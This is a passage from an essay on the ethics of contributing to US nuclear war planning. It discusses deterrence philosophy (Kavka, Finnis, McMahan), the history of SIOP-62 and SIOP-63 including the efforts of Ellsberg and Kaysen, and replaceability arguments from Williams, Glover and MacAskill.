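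Kavka did not claim that his argument justified any actual policy. He thought that real situations would rarely meet his conditions, because bluffing usually has a fair chance of working, though nuclear deterrence might be an exception. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, agreed with most of Kavka's analysis but stressed that ordinary cases of deterrence do not present the paradox. Forming the intention can be wrong simply because it is too risky or unlikely to succeed. Kavka assumes that deterrence very likely works, but people disagree about whether it does in real cases.

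### The case for an absolute prohibition

The most thorough argument against this reasoning is *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, 1987). Finnis, Boyle and Grisez were conservative Catholics who expected the Soviet Union to dominate the West if the West disarmed, and they thought Western governments had a duty to resist it. But they held that nobody may intend to kill innocent people, even to fulfil that duty.

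The West threatened to destroy a Soviet city if the Soviets destroyed a Western one, and to devastate Soviet society once the West had nothing left to defend. Officials often said that they did not target civilians "as such". Finnis answered that where a bomb is aimed does not settle what the attacker intends. The men who chose the aim point at Hiroshima put it next to an army camp, but they meant the destruction of the city to shock Japan out of the war, so the deaths were a means and not a side effect. Grisez (1982) made the same point about threats in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*. He argued that mass death is part of the harm meant to frighten the adversary, so whoever adopts the threat intends those deaths.

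In their view, the intention to kill is still wrong when it is conditional. Hanink's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* takes an example from the book, in which a bank robber seizes a hostage and resolves to kill him if the guards attack. The robber expects the guards to hold back and has no wish to kill, but he has still formed a murderous intention. His position closely resembles that of a president who threatens to retaliate, and Kavka would have to say that the two differ only in the harm each is trying to prevent.

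Grisez also rejected weighing Soviet rule against nuclear death. He argued that no common scale exists for comparing them, so people choose first and then call their choice the lesser evil. Hanink adds that people have used the same method to reach opposite conclusions, both "better dead than Red" and "better Red than dead". The objection is a good one against a contributor who counts freedom as well as lives, but it is weaker against the expected-deaths condition, which only compares deaths. Against that condition, the three authors have to rely on their absolute prohibition. They admitted that the results of disarming might be worse, and according to The New York Review of Books they acknowledged that many readers would find something perverse in their logic.

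They held that nobody may do anything that, in the words Hanink quotes, "adopts, participates in, or supports" the deterrent. Legislators should oppose bills to maintain it, and military personnel should refuse orders to do so. Even the commander of a missile submarine must leave the post, and the government must disarm at once, without waiting for the other side.

A contributor might answer that he hopes the president is bluffing. Finnis replied that even if a president is secretly bluffing, the people who build and arm the missiles cannot be, because they do their whole part in advance. An engineer who finishes a warhead has made the killing possible and has no later chance to hold back. He also has no good reason to believe that any president is bluffing. A leader's private scruples therefore do not excuse the contributor, although this argument does not show that the engineer himself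 intends anyone's death.

Finnis thought that citizens could morally pay their taxes, because the money goes into a general fund and they can intend it for good purposes. They could also vote for a candidate who supports the deterrent, to keep out someone worse. The tax argument would not excuse a weapons engineer, because his work goes directly into the weapons.

Critics have mostly attacked the absolute rule against killing innocents. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a free society may break the rule when a totalitarian enemy threatens its existence, though those who do so still bear guilt. The religious ethicist James Turner Johnson, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, found the book compelling on its own terms but wrong. He thought protection for noncombatants had grown out of history and prudence, and that the book wrongly treated it as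 an absolute command.

The Catholic Church has become less accepting of nuclear deterrence. In 1982 Pope John Paul II said that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. By 2018 Pope Francis had condemned even possessing nuclear weapons. In *The Church Says 'No' to Nuclear Weapons* (2018), the Jesuit Drew Christiansen began to sketch what this implied for experts in the nuclear field, and suggested that strategic analysts and bomb designers would need guidance of their own.

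### Risk instead of intention

Jeff McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, opposed nuclear deterrence but thought that the argument from intention was a bad reason to oppose it. He argued that if the prohibition on intending to use nuclear weapons is not absolute, good enough consequences can outweigh it, so deterrence might still be justified. If the prohibition is absolute, a government that successfully deters war for fifty years acts just as wrongly as one that burns cities. McMahan thought that even people who used the argument did not believe this. The American Catholic bishops, for example, condemned the intention but accepted deterrence for the time being, which they would never have done with the burning of cities.

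He then described two countries that face the same nuclear-armed enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked, while Incertia's leaders have scruples and deliberately avoid deciding whether to retaliate. The enemy senses this hesitation, so Incertia is more likely to be attacked. Its leaders might well retaliate under pressure, and because they are more likely to face that choice, they are on balance more likely than Sinceria's to use their weapons. If wrongdoing depends on intention, only Sinceria's leaders do wrong, even though Incertia's policy is more likely to end in mass killing.

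In another of his cases, a leader who alone can release the weapons is certain that he would never do so. The leader's bluff protects millions of people without risking a launch. His officers sincerely intend to fire on his order, so the policy still involves the forbidden intention, but he seems to have a duty to bluff. The engineer who builds the missiles also does no harm, which Finnis would have to deny.

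McMahan proposed a different principle, that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that carries such a risk. He applied it to citizens, in whose name a government would use the weapons, but it applies at least as well to the people who prepare the weapons. Much worse consequences of disarming could override the principle, but it treats killing people as worse than failing to prevent others from killing them. One can express this by giving extra weight to the deaths that a contributor's own side would cause. If those deaths count double, and they make up nearly all of the 600 million in the example above, the plan has to make war almost twelve times less likely instead of six.

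McMahan's principle seems the better way to judge contributors, because two engineers with the same thoughts about deterrence can raise the risk by very different amounts, and the victims have reason to care about the difference. But a contributor who follows it has to estimate the risk, and so loses the certainty that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez offered.

### Applying the defence to SIOP-62

An argument for retaliation covers only part of SIOP-62. In Kavka's example, the threat prevents a nuclear attack, and carrying it out would do no more harm than the attack. But the Joint Chiefs thought that general war would most likely begin over Berlin, with an American first strike. The United States would then have killed hundreds of millions of people in response to the seizure of half a city, which is far more harm than Kavka's third condition allows. A defender can reply that the threat protected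 all of Western Europe from conquest. That is a much larger offence, but to meet the condition, conquest would still have had to be about as bad as several hundred million deaths.

A first-strike plan also adds a new way for nuclear war to begin. Suppose again that without the plan there is a 2 percent chance each year of a Soviet attack that kills 100 million people. With the plan, that chance falls to 0.2 percent, but there is also a 0.2 percent chance that the United States will strike first, because of a lost battle or a mistaken belief that an attack is coming. The total chance of war is then 0.4 percent. If war would now kill 600 million people, the expected toll is 2.4 million a year, compared with 2 million without the plan. The plan fails the condition even though it prevents nine out of ten Soviet attacks. Fear of an American first strike could also have tempted Soviet leaders to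 attack first, which would raise the expected toll further.

China's place on the target list is harder to defend. A threat deters a country only if the country can avoid the harm by behaving differently, and SIOP-62 would have hit China even if China stayed out of the war. The list was also secret, so including China could not have directly deterred anyone. Chinese leaders may have assumed they would be attacked and urged Moscow to be cautious, but a promise to spare a neutral China would have given them a better reason to do so. Planners may have wanted to prevent China from dominating the postwar world, but that is not an aim of deterrence.

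The deaths from fallout in countries such as Finland and India were foreseen but not intended, so the argument of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez applies to them less directly. They still count in full as expected deaths. It is hard to believe that the prospect of Finnish deaths restrained the Soviet leadership, and if it did not, the fallout deaths made the plan worse without making war less likely.

The planned number of Soviet deaths was probably also more than deterrence needed. Grisez's example of the "unacceptable damage" that American policy threatened is the destruction of a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. SIOP-62 would have killed more than half the population. The New York Review of Books describes another view, that the weapons deter merely by existing, because no adversary can be sure that their owners won't use them. If so, the people who made the plan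 more destructive did nothing to prevent a war.

The defence is strongest for people who worked to protect nuclear forces from surprise attack, as Ellsberg was trying to do when he joined RAND. A country that can still retaliate after an attack has less reason to fire first, so this work could make war less likely without adding targets.

### What the long peace shows

The best evidence for deterrence is that no nuclear power has used a nuclear weapon against another since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The United States, the only country to use nuclear weapons in war, did so in 1945 against Japan, which had none. Both facts fit the theory, but they do not show how likely war was.

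If the chance of nuclear war had been 4 percent every year since 1949, the chance of going 77 years without one would have been only about 4 percent, so a steady risk that high is hard to believe. At a steady 1 percent a year, that chance is 46 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 93 percent. The record is therefore compatible with both of the lower risks. They differ by a factor of ten, and in the example with 600 million deaths, a factor of six decides whether the plan saves lives.

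The record also cannot show what would have happened without SIOP-62, or with a smaller version of it. May himself gives part of the credit to arms control and to a dividing line in Europe that both sides recognised in practice.

Near-misses provide evidence about a different part of the condition. In 1960 the radar at Thule misidentified the moon as a missile attack, which showed that a false warning could reach American commanders and that they could recognise one. Estimating the risk requires knowing how often such errors would end in a launch. Ten errors carry a risk of almost 10 percent if each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a launch, but only about 0.1 percent if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In either case the danger counts against the plan, because a false alarm can lead to an American launch only if the United States has weapons ready to fire.

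A contributor in 1961 had only twelve years of this evidence, and even at a 5 percent risk of nuclear war each year, twelve peaceful years were slightly more likely than not. If a plan would multiply the deaths in a war by six, it can reduce the expected deaths only if the chance of war with it is below one in six, even if war would be certain without it. Ellsberg doubted that he would live to collect a pension, and anyone that pessimistic could not defend such a plan on the ground that it was preventing war.

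## The argument for staying to make the plan less deadly

Someone who expects a nuclear war cannot say that the plan for fighting it keeps the peace, but he may still have a good reason to work on it. If he resigns, the plan will still exist, with the same targets. Only people with access to it can take cities off the target list, give a president the option of a smaller attack, or find a fault that might start a war by mistake. *Relation of current plans and posture to proposed requirements*, Bettencourt's note for the Ellsberg archive at UMass Amherst, describes what Ellsberg did in 1961 as a kind of anti-nuclear activism from inside the government.

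### The lesser evil

Suppose a contributor can replace a plan that would kill 300 million people with one that would kill 100 million. If war comes and leaders carry out the new plan instead of the old one, his work saves 200 million lives. Lepora and Goodin would count those lives as a possible justification, while Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would reject the comparison outright.

The argument also assumes that making the plan less deadly doesn't make war more likely. A leader who would never order an attack that kills 300 million people might order one that kills a million. If a new plan would kill a third as many people but leaders are more than three times as likely to use it, the expected number of deaths rises. A milder plan may also deter the enemy less. In 1961, Kaysen noticed that American officials worried about this, though they seldom said so. They feared the Soviets would be tempted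 to attack if they heard that the plan had become more flexible while American forces were still vulnerable.

The case for staying is stronger when the repair does not make an attack more attractive. Kaysen found a fault in how the Strategic Air Command would handle a false alarm. It could launch its bombers on warning and recall them before they crossed a control line about six hours' flight from their bases. But the returning bombers would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again, and another 22 percent of the full force would have taken off during the six-hour flight to the line. A president who recalled the bombers would have a weakened force in the middle of a crisis. Kaysen feared that commanders would therefore refuse to believe that any alarm was false once the bombers were in the air. Nobody without access to the plan could have found this fault. Even this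 repair could add a risk, because leaders may launch bombers more readily if recalling them does little to weaken the force.

### What Ellsberg tried to change

In January 1961, Ellsberg briefed McGeorge Bundy alone, at a meeting arranged by Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense. Ellsberg told him that Eisenhower had delegated launch authority, that American plans for any fight with the Soviets involving more than a brigade centred on a first strike, and that cities were targets however the war began. He also described how a war might start through a false alarm, a miscalculation, a garbled message or an officer acting without the president's authority. The delegation made this more likely, because communications between Washington and Hawaii, and between Hawaii and the western Pacific, each failed about once a day.

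The delegation of authority caught Bundy's attention, but the warning did not end it. Kennedy later renewed it, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, and Johnson reaffirmed it in 1964.

That spring Ellsberg drafted a new "basic national security policy" for the Defense Department, a general statement to guide war planners. *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)* (2017), a page on his website, dates the draft to 9 May. Weapons and Warfare reports that in it he refused to hold the people of Russia, China or Eastern Europe responsible for what their governments did. American forces would therefore try to keep civilian deaths low. They would refrain from indiscriminate attacks on population centres but keep weapons in reserve "to threaten those targets", and preserve a command centre to control those weapons. Ellsberg's plan still threatened Soviet cities, so Finnis would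 have objected to it as well. Bettencourt adds that Ellsberg expected the military to attack the draft and wrote a further paper explaining why the changes were necessary.

Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), originally top secret, records that the Joint Chiefs then sent their commanders a draft of the new policy from the office of Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and asked how they could widen the choices in a nuclear war. McNamara wanted to be able to hold forces in reserve, avoid cities and government centres, and leave out one or more Communist countries. The history dates the Joint Chiefs' message to May 1962, but that is probably a slip for 1961, because the resulting guidance reached the planners in October 1961. It does not name Ellsberg, but the office, the probable date and the contents all fit his draft.

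The commanders agreed that the plan should become more flexible but said they did not yet have the means to avoid population centres. The general policy was never finished. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, McNamara reportedly decided it was not worth "six-eight weeks of arguing inside the Pentagon". The Joint Chiefs had warned that an "overly inhibited" policy could weaken "the offensive spirit", but they put several of the policy's ideas into their October guidance for SIOP-63, the next war plan.

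The journalist Thomas Powers wrote in The New York Review of Books that when he met Ellsberg in 1986, the first thing Ellsberg told him was "I got China off the automatic target list." This is partly true. The October guidance required planners to let a president leave China out of an attack, although the Joint Chiefs had told McNamara that they could already exempt particular countries under SIOP-62. But China remained a target if a Soviet attack cut off the president and his successors. In March 1964 Johnson approved instructions that let commanders respond in that case by attacking China and every Soviet and Chinese ally. He did not allow them to spare China until 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018).

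Ellsberg eventually became much more critical of his work at RAND. According to Powers, Ellsberg concluded that if the analysts' goal was really security, they had been wrong almost all the time.

### Kaysen's small first strike

Kaysen's study of September 1961 went further than Ellsberg's draft because it described a specific attack, a bomber raid that he proposed as an alternative to SIOP-62 in a war over Berlin. He and Harry Rowen, one of McNamara's senior staff, looked for the smallest strike that would disable the Soviet forces able to reach the United States.

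Kaysen counted 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases that bombers would use on the way to America, and 16 points at no more than eight missile sites. He assumed that a second wave could hit the staging bases an hour later, which left 62 aim points for the first wave. Censors removed that assumption from the study, but Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, found it in a staff summary. Kaysen also assumed that 21 bombers could each hit two neighbouring targets, so 41 bombers could cover all 62. He allowed for losing a quarter of the aircraft on the way, which meant sending 55. They would fly in low at many different points, with no more than 15 minutes between the first bomb and the last.

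Kaysen estimated that the raid would kill a million Soviets or fewer, partly because the bombs would burst in the air to limit fallout, compared with well over 100 million under SIOP-62. He wrote that the president's choice might be between this raid and SIOP-62, rather than between this raid and no attack.

Kaysen listed many ways the raid could fail. Soviet bombers might have moved to other bases or already be in the air, missile submarines might be at sea, and the Soviets might detect the raid early enough to launch most of their force. If even a few megatons reached American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, because a handful of large bombs could destroy New York and Chicago. To prevent this, the United States would tell Khrushchev that it was attacking only military targets, had many more bombers waiting, and would strike Soviet cities next if he struck American ones.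 Kaysen admitted that he could only speculate whether this would work.

Whether the raid was the lesser evil depends on how likely it was to turn into the larger war. Assume a million Soviet deaths if the raid stops at the first wave, 117 million if it leads to SIOP-62, and for simplicity no deaths elsewhere. If the chance of escalation is 10 percent, the expected toll is about 13 million, or a ninth of what SIOP-62 would kill. If the chance is 50 percent, the toll is about 59 million, or half, and having the raid available increases expected deaths if it makes an American first strike more than twice as likely.

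Two of Kaysen's colleagues were appalled. Fred Kaplan, who interviewed Kaysen for a history of nuclear planning, reports that Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and adviser, told Kaysen he was crazy. Marcus Raskin, also on the White House staff, compared such work to that of the engineers of the Nazi death trains.

Raskin's comparison is unfair in one way. Engineers who made the death trains run better helped to kill more people, whereas Kaysen was looking for an attack that would kill about a hundredth as many as the existing plan. The comparison is harder to dismiss as a criticism of what Kaysen took for granted. Like an engineer who thinks only about the track and leaves the destination to someone else, he accepted that the United States might start a nuclear war over Berlin and worked on a less deadly way to start it.

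In a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen said that he and Rowen had only wanted to see what such a plan would look like and had not thought it a good idea to carry it out. However, he had asked for something that a president could use. He had attached a draft request to the military, for Kennedy or his military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, to send, for detailed plans "as a matter of the utmost urgency" and an estimate of the earliest date they could be ready.

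Kaysen had a better answer to the claim that making a plan is the first step towards using it. He agreed that the claim had some truth, but pointed out that a government with a plan for a huge strike and none for a small one may be more likely to launch the huge one. He thought his critics had considered only the first of these risks. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that planning a smaller attack must make things worse, but it does not show which risk is greater. By 1986 he was less sure that a sensible plan for a small nuclear strike could exist.

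The study had little effect. On 19 September, Taylor gave Kennedy a summary and sent General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, questions reflecting Kennedy's concerns. Taylor asked whether an attack could leave out cities, China or the Eastern European satellites, and whether a limited first strike was feasible. Lemnitzer answered in October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence" and that greater flexibility was difficult until more American weapons could survive a Soviet attack. Burr reads the reply as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's proposal, which left Kennedy without an alternative to the full plan.

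### The options of 1962

SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. The planners divided its targets into Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces, other military targets outside the main cities, and targets inside cities. If the United States expected an attack and struck first, the president could order strikes on nuclear forces alone or on all military targets outside cities. In retaliation, he could choose either of these or an attack on all three groups of targets. Under any of the five options, he could spare China or the Soviet satellite states.

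These options gave the reformers much of what they wanted, but the Strategic Air Command history shows how the military limited them. When several options needed the same weapons, planners had to favour the largest option. They gave the lowest priority to retaliating against nuclear forces alone, which Lemnitzer doubted anyone would order. Planners also had to reserve enough weapons to do "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. There were supposedly as many as 4,000 ways to carry out the plan, but choosing among them required communications that an attack might destroy. A former deputy director of the planning staff preferred to trust the commanders in the field.

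The plan was also no smaller than SIOP-62. Its forces carried 3,419 weapons in August 1962, and the planners expected 3,711 by December. Kaysen had counted 3,423 for SIOP-62, but his figure included forces in Europe that the later figures leave out, so the real total probably rose. The planners tried to reduce fallout on friendly and neutral countries by using smaller bombs and exploding them higher up. Under some conditions the doses still exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits, but the Chiefs approved the plan anyway.

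The National Security Archive cites a 1962 estimate that a surprise American attack on military and urban targets would kill 70 million Soviet people. The Defense Department estimated that an attack on military targets alone would kill 55 million if the bombs exploded on the ground. On these figures, sparing the cities would have prevented only about a fifth of the deaths. Air bursts would have produced less fallout and presumably killed fewer people.

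During the missile crisis, Kennedy publicly threatened "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if any missile from Cuba struck a country in the Americas. Powers reports that Ellsberg, who knew the war plan, wondered whether the speechwriter understood what he was saying.

### Destroying "viable" societies

In June 1964 the Joint Staff, which works for the Joint Chiefs, reviewed the guidance and kept the five options. For the top-priority targets, the planners now aimed for a 95 percent chance of severe damage, up from 90 percent. The Joint Staff also examined what it would take to destroy the Soviet Union and China "as viable societies". They thought the existing goals, which included destroying 70 percent of Soviet industrial floor space, were enough for the Soviet Union.

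China was more difficult because 84 percent of its people lived in the countryside. Killing 30 percent of the population, or 212 million people, would require "an exorbitant weight of effort". The Joint Staff proposed instead to destroy 30 cities and half of China's industrial floor space, and to kill 30 percent of its urban population. It also considered judging attacks mainly by how many people they killed, and less by the damage to industry. Historians do not know whether the planners adopted this standard.

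The National Security Archive sees McNamara's influence in the language of the review. His idea of "assured destruction" meant keeping enough weapons to destroy a fixed share of the Soviet population and economy after a Soviet attack. It implied a smaller force and a shorter target list than the SIOP's, but the Joint Staff used similar percentages to work out how to destroy a society. McNamara later said that he and the president could have improvised a smaller attack during a war, but conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives".

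Aiming at weapons instead of cities also gave the military a reason to ask for more weapons. As the United States found more Soviet nuclear sites, planners added them to the target list, and the Pentagon needed more warheads to cover them. By 1969 the smallest option in the war plan would have sent about 1,750 weapons against Soviet nuclear forces. The raid Kaysen had designed earlier had 88 aim points, though Soviet forces had grown since then.

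Insiders may have achieved more in the 1960s by limiting how many missiles the country bought. In his interview with WGBH, Kaysen recalled that the Air Force had wanted perhaps 10,000 missiles, while McNamara asked for 1,000 of the new land-based Minuteman missiles. Kaysen and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, argued that 500 or 600 would do. They lost, but McNamara's number was still far below the Air Force's. Kaysen said McNamara had also considered Kennedy's campaign promises and what the Air Force would accept, so the analysts' arguments were only part of the reason for the result.

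President Nixon inherited the same five major options, according to the National Security Archive. He was aghast at their size and had officials search for more limited ones. He hoped these would prevent escalation, but also make nuclear weapons more useful in diplomacy. Sorensen and Raskin therefore had good reason to worry about smaller options. However, no president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, so the fear that smaller options would lead to one has not come true.

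### Miller, Butler and the end of the Cold War

For most of the Cold War, civilians could issue guidance but could not check how the target planners used it. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, explains that the planners worked in Nebraska with little civilian scrutiny. They drew up plans without reference to the guidance of Presidents Carter and Reagan, who had asked for limited strikes and ways to spare cities. Pentagon civilians gained some control in the mid-1980s but did not review the whole plan thoroughly until the Cold War was over or nearly over.

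Franklin Miller, a civilian official at the Pentagon, led a review of the targets from 1989 to 1991. General Lee Butler took command of the Strategic Air Command, and with it the target planning staff, in January 1991. He later said the plan he inherited assigned about 10,000 weapons to 12,500 targets. He called it "the single most absurd and irresponsible document" he had ever reviewed, with the possible exception of the Soviet war plan. By Kaplan's account, Miller's review cut the number of weapons the plan required to just under 6,000.

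| Plan | Targets | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| SIOP-62, 1961 | 3,729, at 1,077 aim points | 3,423 |
| SIOP-63, December 1962 | still secret | 3,711, without forces in Europe |
| The plan Butler inherited, 1991 | 12,500 | about 10,000 |
| After Miller's review | no figure | just under 6,000 |

Between 1961 and 1991 the number of targets more than tripled and the number of weapons almost tripled, although several presidents and many officials tried to make the plan more selective. Even after Miller's review, the plan required far more weapons than SIOP-62. An analyst who joined in 1961 to make the plan smaller could have worked on it for his whole career without seeing it shrink.

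### Who deserves the credit

The options in SIOP-63 are the best evidence that insiders made a difference, because General Power, who directed the target planning, would have left them out. In July 1961 he told the Joint Chiefs that he could prepare the next plan under the old instructions if new ones did not arrive by 1 August. If McNamara's office had not demanded changes, SIOP-63 would probably have looked much like SIOP-62.

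It is harder to tell how much of the change was due to Ellsberg. Kennedy wanted more choices in a war, and Kistiakowsky had criticised SIOP-62 before it took effect. The Atlantic commander's representative on the planning staff wanted a much shorter target list and a reserve force, and his Pacific counterpart also thought the plan excessive. Provisions that several people had already proposed would probably have been adopted without Ellsberg. Better evidence of his influence would be provisions in the October guidance that appeared in his draft but not in earlier papers by Rowen and others.

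Some changes clearly depended on the president. For example, only Johnson could withdraw the instructions under which his commanders might have attacked China even if it had stayed out of the war. An adviser may have persuaded him to do so, but showing that would require a dated memorandum making the case.

The reductions around 1991 are hard to attribute because several causes overlapped. Miller began his review before the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, dissolved in July 1991. That month, the American and Soviet presidents signed a treaty limiting each country to 6,000 strategic warheads, as the treaty counted them. A record of which targets the planners removed, when and why, would help to separate these causes. If they dropped targets in Poland because Poland was no longer an enemy, the end of the Cold War explains the change. If they dropped targets because the treaty left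 them with fewer warheads, the negotiators deserve the credit. But if Miller's staff found that several weapons were aimed at something unimportant, and removed them while the Soviet threat and the American arsenal were unchanged, the staff deserve the credit. Burr notes that the records of how civilians gained control of the plan remain classified.

Miller and Butler also had much more authority than Ellsberg. Butler commanded the planners, and Miller could examine their work with the Pentagon's backing. Ellsberg could only draft guidance and hope that the planners would follow it, and outside analysts could lose what access they had. In August 1961 Power complained that the Navy had let civilian organisations take part in a war game of SIOP-62, and the Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from games based on current plans. An analyst who stays to improve a plan therefore depends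 on the people whose work he wants to change, and can expect to achieve less than an official who can give them orders.

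## The argument that someone else would do the work

A contributor who has little hope of improving a plan may still see no point in leaving, because someone else would soon replace him. The strength of this excuse depends on his replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if he did not. Philosophers often discuss replaceability through the case of George, a chemist whom Bernard Williams (1973) described in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*.

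George has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides. He also knows that if George refuses, the post will go to a man who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. This man's zeal is part of the reason the older chemist wants George to take it.

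A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results for everyone, would tell George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought utilitarians would find this answer obvious, and he wanted to show what they had to ignore to reach it. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine he called negative responsibility. So it doesn't matter to them that the extra harm would result from another chemist's choice rather than George's.

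Williams thought a utilitarian could not justify refusing the job by counting George's misery in it. If taking the job is right, a utilitarian has to regard George's guilt about it as a mistake, and the guilt is only one man's. George would also not set a bad example to the public, since hardly anyone would notice what he did.

Williams's own objection was about commitments, the causes and attachments that people build their lives around. George's opposition to these weapons might be one. A utilitarian counts the satisfaction George gets from his cause as one item in a large sum, which other people can change at any time. If a zealous chemist is also looking for work, the utilitarian requires George to act against his conviction. Williams thought this demand cuts a person off from the convictions his actions come from, and he called it "an attack on his integrity". He concluded that the utilitarian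 answer was wrong for George.

Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right in this case, though not obviously so. A war planner's position is more like George's, since the job may go against his convictions and the people who could be harmed are far away and may never be. But far more lives are at stake than in Jim's case, and if nineteen can outweigh Jim's objection to killing, a planner can hardly rely on integrity alone when his refusal would lead to thousands of deaths.

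### Keeping one's hands clean

The usual reply to Williams is that George is putting his own conscience ahead of other people's welfare. Jonathan Glover made this reply at length in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He named the principle he was attacking after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man refuses to take part in a lie, even if the lie comes to rule the world without his help. Glover objected that someone who follows this principle when it leads to a worse result avoids taking part himself, but other people are likely to suffer for it.

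Williams expected the charge of squeamishness and answered that it works only on someone who already thinks as a utilitarian. To George, his revulsion expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, and is not just an unpleasant experience to weigh against other people's interests. Calling him squeamish does not show that this judgement is mistaken.

Glover thought that this answer had some force but serious limits. A person can overrule a strong moral feeling without losing his integrity. Someone horrified by experiments on animals, for example, may consider what medicine has learned from them and decide that his first reaction was exaggerated. Moral feelings are also hard to distinguish from the effects of upbringing. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday, and the guilt may feel just like a believer's. Glover also suspected that people confuse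 judging an act with judging the person who does it. We can admire a man who says he could not bring himself to shoot, and still think that he should have shot. Glover was less patient with an imagined traveller who lets nineteen more people die because he has read an article by Bernard Williams on integrity.

The charge that people who refuse are just keeping their own hands clean applies only if refusing makes things worse for others. Williams designed George's case so that refusing does make things worse, because his replacement is certain to take the post and will work harder at it. In most real cases, neither is certain. If the next candidate is no better than George, or the post might stay empty for a year, refusing slows the research, so a utilitarian also has a reason to refuse.

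### Small shares and ready replacements

Glover distinguished two excuses that people often confuse. One is that a person's own part is too small to matter, and the other is that the same thing will happen whatever he does.

Glover answers the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they want to do it again but have begun to feel guilty. One of them points out that nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers go just as hungry, but every bandit can say that he did no noticeable harm to anyone. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, a person who supplies a hundredth of it has done a hundredth of the harm. Parfit's example of the torturers raises the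 same problem.

Glover's example of bandits stealing beans from bowls does not answer the excuse that someone else will do the work, because the beans would have stayed in the bowls if the bandits had not taken them. Glover noted that a chemist on a weapons project can often say truthfully that someone else would take his place. But almost anyone could say this, because there will always be somebody willing to work even as a hired killer or to run the gas chambers in a concentration camp.

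In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill applied the same reasoning to good work. Suppose a doctor at a charity saves ten lives a week, and the person who would otherwise have had her job would save nine. By taking the job, she saves one additional life a week. MacAskill used this to argue that many graduates would do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away. He thought this was sometimes true even of careers he called morally controversial, including the arms industry.

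People usually object to such careers because they harm others. MacAskill answered that this objection may not apply when nobody is worse off because the person took the job. In his example, if an engineer refuses a job at a petrochemical company, someone else will do the work and the company will probably emit just as much carbon dioxide. If she would cause slightly lower emissions than her replacement, everyone they harm is better off because she took the job. George could say the same about the people his laboratory's weapons might kill. But a designer who is much better than the next candidate could not, because he would make the weapons more dangerous.

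Taken alone, this reasoning would also excuse a hit man whose client has another killer ready. To avoid this result, MacAskill put hit men and concentration camp guards in a separate class of reprehensible careers and gave further reasons against them, including that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring himself to do such work. He noted that these jobs are usually illegal, but legality is little help in deciding whether the target planners of 1961 belong in that class, since their work was legal and included planning to bomb cities.

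### The arithmetic of refusing

Let q be the probability that someone else fills the post, and r that person's productivity as a share of the contributor's own. If the contributor accepts, his whole contribution goes into the weapon or plan. If he refuses, the expected contribution from that post is qr of what his would have been. Refusing therefore removes a share of

1 − qr

In MacAskill's example q is 1 and r is 0.9, so the doctor accounts for a tenth of the lives saved.

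Suppose a war plan creates a 1 percent risk of Ellsberg's total of 600 million deaths, for an expected toll of 6 million. A contributor responsible for a thousandth of that risk accounts for 6,000 expected deaths if no one would replace him. If there is a 90 percent chance that someone would, and the replacement would be 80 percent as productive, refusing the work reduces those expected deaths by 28 percent, or 1,680.

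| Chance that someone fills the post (q) | Replacement's productivity (r) | Share removed by refusing | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 6,000 fewer |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 28% | 1,680 fewer |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 1.3 | −30% | 1,800 more |

The last row describes George's situation, with an invented figure for the other man's zeal. Refusing does more harm than good whenever r is greater than 1/q. If q, the chance that the post is filled, is 0.9, the replacement has to be at least 11 percent more productive than George before George's argument for accepting works.

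Replaceability reduces the number of expected deaths that refusal would prevent, but when the stakes are this high, even a large reduction still leaves many. For refusal to prevent less than one expected death, qr would have to be above 0.9998, and nobody can know so precisely who will be hired and how well they will work. But the calculation assumes that the work makes the world more dangerous. Someone who believes in deterrence would count the 6,000 expected deaths as lives saved and conclude that he should stay.

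If a contributor discounts the harm he does because someone else would do the work, he must apply the same discount to the lives he saves by staying to make the plan less deadly.

### What the formula leaves out

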